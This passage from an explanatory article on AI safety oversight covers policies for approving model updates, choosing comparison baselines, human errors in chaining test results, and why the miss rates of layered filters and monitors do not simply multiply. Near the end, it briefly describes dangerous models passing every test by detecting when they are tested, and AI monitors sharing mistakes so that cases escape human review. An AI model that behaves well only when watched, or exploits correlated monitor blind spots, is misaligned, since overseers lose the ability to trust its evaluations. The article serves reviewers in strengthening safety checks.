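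The second policy gives the company a larger budget whenever it proves that a version is strictly better than the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues count these benchmarks rather than approvals because a company could otherwise keep earning budget by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other. Benchmarks prevent this, since two versions can't each be strictly better than the other. Being strictly better is also transitive if the patients and data stay the same, so a new benchmark only has to beat the previous one.

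The extra caution slows improvement. When the company simply retrained its model on a growing set of data, every policy that allowed updates reached a final sensitivity of about 95%, but the stricter ones took longer to get there. Their average sensitivity was therefore about 1.5 points lower than with testing only against the last version. Approving every update worked best in this simulation because nearly all the updates were good.

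The guarantees depend on conditions staying the same. In another simulation, the relative quality of the versions changed over time, so a bad update could look better when tested. The first strict policy then ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. The limit on errors also applies to each window, not to the product's whole life. Over 200 time steps, a budget of 0.2 per window still permits two or three bad approvals on average. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that neither strict policy can control errors indefinitely without a large loss in average performance.

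### Choosing the versions to compare with

A common suggestion is to compare each update with the original version as well as the last one. This stops a model from falling far below where it started, but it doesn't protect later gains. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 80% in the original version to 95%, and then ten updates lower it by 1.5 points each. If both comparisons allow a two-point drop, every update passes, even though the refusal rate ends up back at 80%.

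Comparing each update with the best version so far as well closes this gap. The second losing update would bring the rate to 92%, three points below the best, and fail. If the measurements are exact, the total loss can never exceed the two-point margin. The best version may differ between categories of harmful request, so the developer should keep a separate record for each. But with nine independent categories and a 5% false alarm rate in each, there is a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. A second test on new prompts in the flagged category can settle most of these cases.

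OpenAI publishes results that allow part of this comparison. For GPT-5.5 and three earlier models, it reports the share of responses that stayed within its policies in deliberately difficult conversations. These are five of the nine categories:

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 70.6% | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.2% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
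| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 86.8% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 95.9% |
| Violence | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 84.6% |

Of the nine categories, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4 in six but higher than GPT-5.1 in seven. OpenAI says that most of the declines from GPT-5.4 are not statistically significant, and that the decline for hate came from translation requests that don't break its rules. So there is no sign of a long decline across these four models, which a comparison with GPT-5.4 alone could not have shown. Extremism deserves the most attention because GPT-5.5 scored lower on it than all three earlier models.

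One weakness is that the reference models may have changed too. OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models, so their scores can differ from those at launch. That makes the comparison fair to users choosing between models today, but changes in the reference models can hide drift. To measure drift, a developer needs a saved copy of the original model, or its original responses, so that the current grader can score the old and new responses together.

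Even a good set of references covers only what the tests measure. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy for the updates in between. Anthropic does something similar on a shorter cycle, publishing a full risk report at intervals and explaining in each new model's system card whether that model changes the assessment. Anthropic described the overall alignment risk for Sonnet 5 as unchanged since its last assessments, but higher than for models released before Claude Mythos Preview. A reader who saw only "unchanged" would have missed the earlier increase.

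## How overseers misjudge a chain of results

An auditor can have all the data needed to see that a chain fails and still conclude that it holds. Psychologists have produced this mistake in the laboratory. Overseers can make a related mistake by multiplying the miss rates of several safety checks as though the checks failed independently, which makes the combination look much stronger than it is.

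### Students who chained against the evidence

Von Sydow and colleagues asked students in Göttingen to imagine being biologists studying microbes with three phases of life. In each phase, a microbe either makes a certain pigment or doesn't. The students looked at drawings of 40 microbes, sorted by whether they had made the pigment. As in the 400-prompt table, each pigment predicted the next (75% against 25%), but the first and third pigments were unrelated.

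The students then rated how strongly the first pigment went with the third, on a scale from −100 (never together) through 0 (unrelated) to +100 (always together). The correct answer was 0, but someone who relied on the two links and the Markov condition would answer about +24. A control group saw only the first and third phases.

Over three experiments, the researchers made the true relation easier to see:

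| What the main group could see | Students in both groups | Average answer, main group | Average answer, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring phases only, two at a time | 62 | +25 | −12 |
| All three phases, removed before the last question | 64 | +26 | −10 |
| All three phases, in view during the last question | 64 | +17 | −9 |

Each average has a standard error of about 6 or 7 points. The control groups' averages are therefore compatible with 0, while the main groups' are clearly above it. The fall from +26 to +17 could be chance, so there is little evidence that having the data in view helped.

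The main group had more to look at, but confusion alone would probably have moved its answers towards 0 rather than towards the value that the chain predicts. These students had just given positive answers about both links, and the possibility that they simply kept answering positively is harder to dismiss.

*Transitive reasoning distorts induction in causal chains* (von Sydow, Hagmayer and Meder, 2016) reports two experiments in which both the observed data and the inference through the middle event influenced people's answers.

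### Betting on a chain

Hebbelmann and von Sydow tested whether people would bet money on such a chain. They showed 84 people almost 200 cases. In each case, a company bought shares in another company or didn't, rose or fell on an index, got a good or bad review, and gained or lost value. These are the four events described earlier, where each raises the chance of the next by 50 percentage points but the first lowers the chance of the last by 50.

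Everyone saw the same cases. The groups differed only in which relations the researchers told them to watch and then asked them to rate along the way. At the end, participants learned whether one more company had bought shares, and they divided 100 cents between the two possible outcomes for its value:

| Relations the group watched | Average rating of the first-to-last relation | Cents bet on the likelier outcome |
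|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring events only | +36 | 32 |
| Neighbouring events, and first with last | +5 | 52 |
| First with last only | −28 | 67 |

The data implied a rating of −50, while the chain implied about +12. The people who watched only the links therefore got the direction wrong, and they also believed the relation was much stronger than the links supported.

The likelier outcome occurred in 75% of cases, so someone who bet x cents on it could expect to win 25 + x/2 cents. The group that watched the links could expect 41 cents, less than the 50 that splitting the money equally between the two outcomes would have guaranteed. The group that watched the ends could expect 58.

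In a second experiment, 94 participants placed bets throughout and saw how much they had won each time. To control for a habit of answering positively, the researchers reversed the first link for some participants, so that the chain predicted a negative relation while the data showed a positive one. The group that watched the links still put only 44 of 100 points on the more likely outcome, compared with 79 for the group that watched the ends. The group that watched both put 53 points on it and did not improve over four bets, though they may have split their points almost equally out of caution.

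The ratings in this experiment are weaker evidence than the bets. The group that watched the links leaned only 8 points in the chain's direction, which could be chance. The paper reports significant differences between all three groups, but if the groups were about equal in size, its averages and spreads support a significant difference only between the two groups that watched a single kind of relation. These results date from 2014, and Hebbelmann and von Sydow (2017) returned to the subject in a journal article, *Betting on transitivity in probabilistic causal chains*.

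The difference between the groups is the most useful finding for an AI company, because its teams usually work like the group that did worst. The fine-tuning team hands a model to the reinforcement learning team, which hands it to the product team, and each studies its own link. A company can copy the best group with little effort by asking one person to compare the first and last stages before they see any results for the links.

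### When people refuse to chain

People who agree that A causes B and that B causes C don't always agree that A causes C. *Causal networks or causal islands?* (Johnson and Ahn, 2015) reports five experiments on this. Participants agreed that exercising causes people to drink water, with thirst as the middle step. They mostly didn't agree that having sex causes nausea, with pregnancy as the middle step, even though they considered both links strong.

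Johnson and Ahn favour the explanation that people store causal knowledge in separate chunks, or schemas. Exercise, thirst and water belong to a single familiar schema. Most people have a schema for sex and pregnancy and another for pregnancy and nausea, but none that joins them. Johnson and Ahn's later review, *Causal Mechanisms* (2017), describes how they ruled out two better reasons for rejecting a chain. The links in the rejected chains were as strong as those in the accepted ones, and the rejected chains also met the Markov condition.

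The review also describes an experiment by Rips and Gentner about a pan of water in a closed room. Participants very often said that one physical quantity, such as air temperature, changes a second and that the second changes a third, but that the first doesn't change the third.

The kind of mechanism linking a cause to its effect also influences people's judgments. Nagel and Stephan (2015), in *Mediators or Alternative Explanations*, told 139 people about a school class in which one sex got better sports grades. Some then learned that these pupils were more muscular or agile, and others that the teacher liked them more. Those who heard about the teacher became less willing to call a pupil's sex crucial for the grade, although both groups estimated the frequencies about equally well. In a second experiment, a human decision in the middle of the chain had this effect only when it broke a norm.

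These findings don't necessarily contradict the microbe experiments, because the studies asked different questions. Von Sydow and colleagues asked how often two things go together, Johnson and Ahn asked whether one thing causes another, and Nagel and Stephan asked how well one thing explains another. Someone can reasonably say that a pupil's sex isn't the real explanation for a grade and still use it to predict the grade. Similarly, an overseer who says that fine-tuning "isn't really why" the app refuses a prompt may be right about the explanation, but the early test could still be a good predictor.

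Familiarity is a poor guide to whether results will hold at later stages. An overseer may accept "the model learned to refuse, so the app refuses" because it is easy to follow, even if the links are weak. The same overseer may reject a chain with strong links because it starts from an obscure measurement, such as the loss on held-out examples that predicted final scores so well in the experiments of Kang and colleagues.

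A reviewer can recognise this problem when a report supports its conclusion by describing how training works and gives few numbers for the last stage. The reviewer should then ask which result at the last stage would have contradicted that description, and whether anyone looked for it.

### Counting the early result twice

*Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* (Rottman and Hastie, 2015) examines the opposite situation, in which the Markov condition holds but people reason as though it doesn't. In the study, 51 students saw 32 cases of a chain of three bodily measurements, each either high or low. Each measurement after the first was high 75% of the time if the one before it was high, and 25% of the time if the one before it was low.

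The students then estimated the value at one end when they knew the middle and the other end. If the middle was high, the correct answer was 75% regardless of the other end. Their average answer was almost right (78%) when the other end was also high, but too pessimistic (59%) when it was low.

Neither experience with the cases nor a payment of 8 cents for each correct answer removed the error. Across this chain and two similar problems, one in which a measurement affected two others and one in which two measurements affected a third, 44 of the 51 students leaned in the wrong direction. The students got no feedback on their answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the error would persist if students were corrected.

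The habit has a sensible basis. A value recorded as "high" may be only just high, and a low value next to it makes this more likely. In a second study, Rottman and Hastie gave 50 other students measurements on a scale from 0 to 100, which leaves less room for such doubts. The effect of the far value in the chain was no longer statistically significant, although it remained when one measurement affected two others. A single pass or fail from an AI evaluation is as coarse as "high" or "low", so giving the early result some weight can be correct. But in the cases the students had seen, the far value carried no extra information.

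People assume the Markov condition when it fails and violate it when it holds. Both errors could come from a habit of expecting good results to go with good results all along a chain. Someone with this habit will expect early refusals to predict refusals in the app, and to still predict more refusals when the result in between is known. Hebbelmann and von Sydow suggest a similar connection, because their participants' ratings were more positive than the chain implied.

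Someone writing a safety report may make this error by treating a pass after fine-tuning and another after reinforcement learning as two pieces of evidence about the app, and so be more confident than the results justify. A reviewer should compare prompts that had the same result after reinforcement learning. If those that passed after fine-tuning do no better in the app than those that failed, the earlier pass adds no evidence beyond the later result.

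### What carries over to overseers

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online volunteers. None of the experiments tested AI models acting as judges or people who evaluate AI systems, so the results don't show how often these evaluators make such errors.

Evaluators have some clear advantages over the students. The students had about a minute to inspect drawings, or watched cases pass one at a time, and had to estimate frequencies by eye. An evaluator with a table of results can count the cases. Many evaluators also have statistical training and colleagues who check their work.

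But evaluators often lack the evidence the students had. The control groups found the answer in the microbe drawings. A company with one summary for each link has nothing that could contradict the chain, so an overseer who expects good results to continue will see no evidence against that expectation. We can reasonably expect AI overseers to err in the same direction, but we can't estimate the size of their error from ratings of microbes.

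Shared wording can also make unconnected results look like a chain. Causal Map's *transitivity trap* (2025), a note for people who chart cause and effect from interviews, describes a pig farmer who says that compensation for pig diseases gave him more cash and a wheat farmer who says that more cash let him buy more seed. Both mention more cash, but it doesn't follow that pig diseases lead to seed purchases, because the statements come from different people. Similarly, the phrase "safe after reinforcement learning" can make two results seem to connect when the teams tested different kinds of prompt.

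A reviewer will usually find an unsupported chain in the last paragraph of a report. The report has a table comparing each pair of adjacent stages, followed by a sentence in the report saying that the model "remained safe throughout development", but no table compares the first stage with the last. The reviewer should ask how many prompts have results from both of those stages. If there are none, the sentence is a prediction, and the report should present it as one.

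### Multiplying the miss rates of several checks

Companies rarely rely on a single safeguard. Suppose the bank's app has a filter that reads each request and a monitor that reads each answer. In separate tests, each missed 10% of harmful requests. The company multiplies 10% by 10% and reports that only 1% of harmful requests will get past both.

This assumes that a request which got past the filter is no harder for the monitor than any other. If the two checks tend to miss the same requests, the true figure is higher, and the correlation between their misses determines by how much. Write p for the miss rate of each check and ρ for the correlation. For outcomes that either happen or don't, the correlation is

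ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The top of the fraction is how much more often the checks miss together than they would by chance. The bottom is the largest value this can take, which it reaches when both checks miss exactly the same requests. Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The company has underestimated the leak by a factor of more than five. The monitor misses 10% of all harmful requests but 55% of those the filter missed, which are the only ones the app needs it to catch.

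When the miss rates differ, the correlation can look harmless even if one check is useless. Suppose the filter misses 10% of harmful requests, the monitor misses 2%, and every request the monitor misses also gets past the filter. The filter then adds nothing, yet the correlation is only 0.43. (With unequal rates p and q, the bottom of the fraction becomes √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)), and the top uses pq instead of p².) A reviewer should therefore ask for the joint miss rate rather than accept a statement that the correlation is moderate.

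### Why separate checks miss the same things

Two checks can share misses without sharing any code or data, because some requests are harder for everyone. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain and each check misses 3% of them. The other 10% are cleverly disguised, and each check misses 73% of those. Each check's overall miss rate is then 10%. Suppose also that the checks are completely independent within each kind of request. The more checks the company adds, the more misleading the multiplication becomes:

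| Number of checks | Leak if miss rates multiply | Leak with plain and disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.8% |

With four checks, the company's estimate is too low by a factor of almost 300. Two checks stop nearly all the plain requests, and each further check stops only about a quarter of the remaining disguised ones. An attacker who sends only disguised requests gets 53% of them past two checks, so even the correct average understates how often someone trying to cause harm would succeed.

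Software engineers met this problem decades ago, when some hoped to make critical systems reliable by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. They assumed that the teams would make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this assumption by running 27 versions of one program, written independently by students at two universities, on a million test inputs each. The individual versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

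Language models have more in common than those students did, because developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

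This figure describes which mistake the models make once both are wrong, so it isn't the ρ in the formula. It still matters for oversight, because a company that runs two AI monitors may send a case to a human only when they disagree. If both make the same mistake, they agree, and no human looks at the case.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Both studies are good reasons not to set the correlation to zero in the formula. But neither gives a value that a company could use for its own monitors, because both used models that are now old and mostly measured answers to test questions.

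Safety tests at successive stages can also miss the same models. Suppose a developer uses three tests, each of which would miss 10% of dangerous models, and claims that a dangerous model has one chance in a thousand of passing all three. If half of each test's misses are models that behave well because they detect when they are being tested, the same models will pass all three tests. At least 5% of dangerous models then get through, which is fifty times the claimed figure.

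### Finding out what another check adds

A reviewer can often spot this error from the numbers. The report gives a miss rate for each safeguard and then a very small combined rate, such as 0.01%, with no test large enough to have measured it. Multiplication is attractive because it produces figures that would take a very large test to check. To show directly that at most 0.01% of harmful requests get past all the checks, with 95% confidence, the company would have to send about 30,000 of them through the whole system and have none get through.

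The question to ask is "Of the harmful requests that the first check missed, what share did the next one catch?" To answer it, the company has to run both checks on the same requests, including those that the filter would normally block. With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the results for 1,000 harmful requests would look like this:

| | Monitor catches | Monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
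| Filter catches | 855 | 45 |
| Filter misses | 45 | 55 |

The monitor catches 45 of the 100 requests that the filter missed. Without the four counts, a reader who knows only that each check misses 100 requests can't tell how many requests both checks miss. Multiplying the two miss rates gives 1%, but the share of requests that both miss could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

A small test can't show whether the two checks fail independently. If the company tries only 100 harmful requests and none gets past both checks, the joint miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, three times the rate the company claims.

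The counts can also change which safeguard the company should choose. Suppose its filter misses 10% of harmful requests and it can add one of two monitors. The first also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.5 to the filter's misses. The second misses 30%, but independently of the filter. Although the first monitor misses less on its own, 5.5% of harmful requests would get past both it and the filter, compared with 3% for the second. The company can do better by building a monitor around requests that got past the filter, since two checks that fail on different things can together miss less than multiplying their miss rates predicts. It then has to measure the joint miss rate on new requests.
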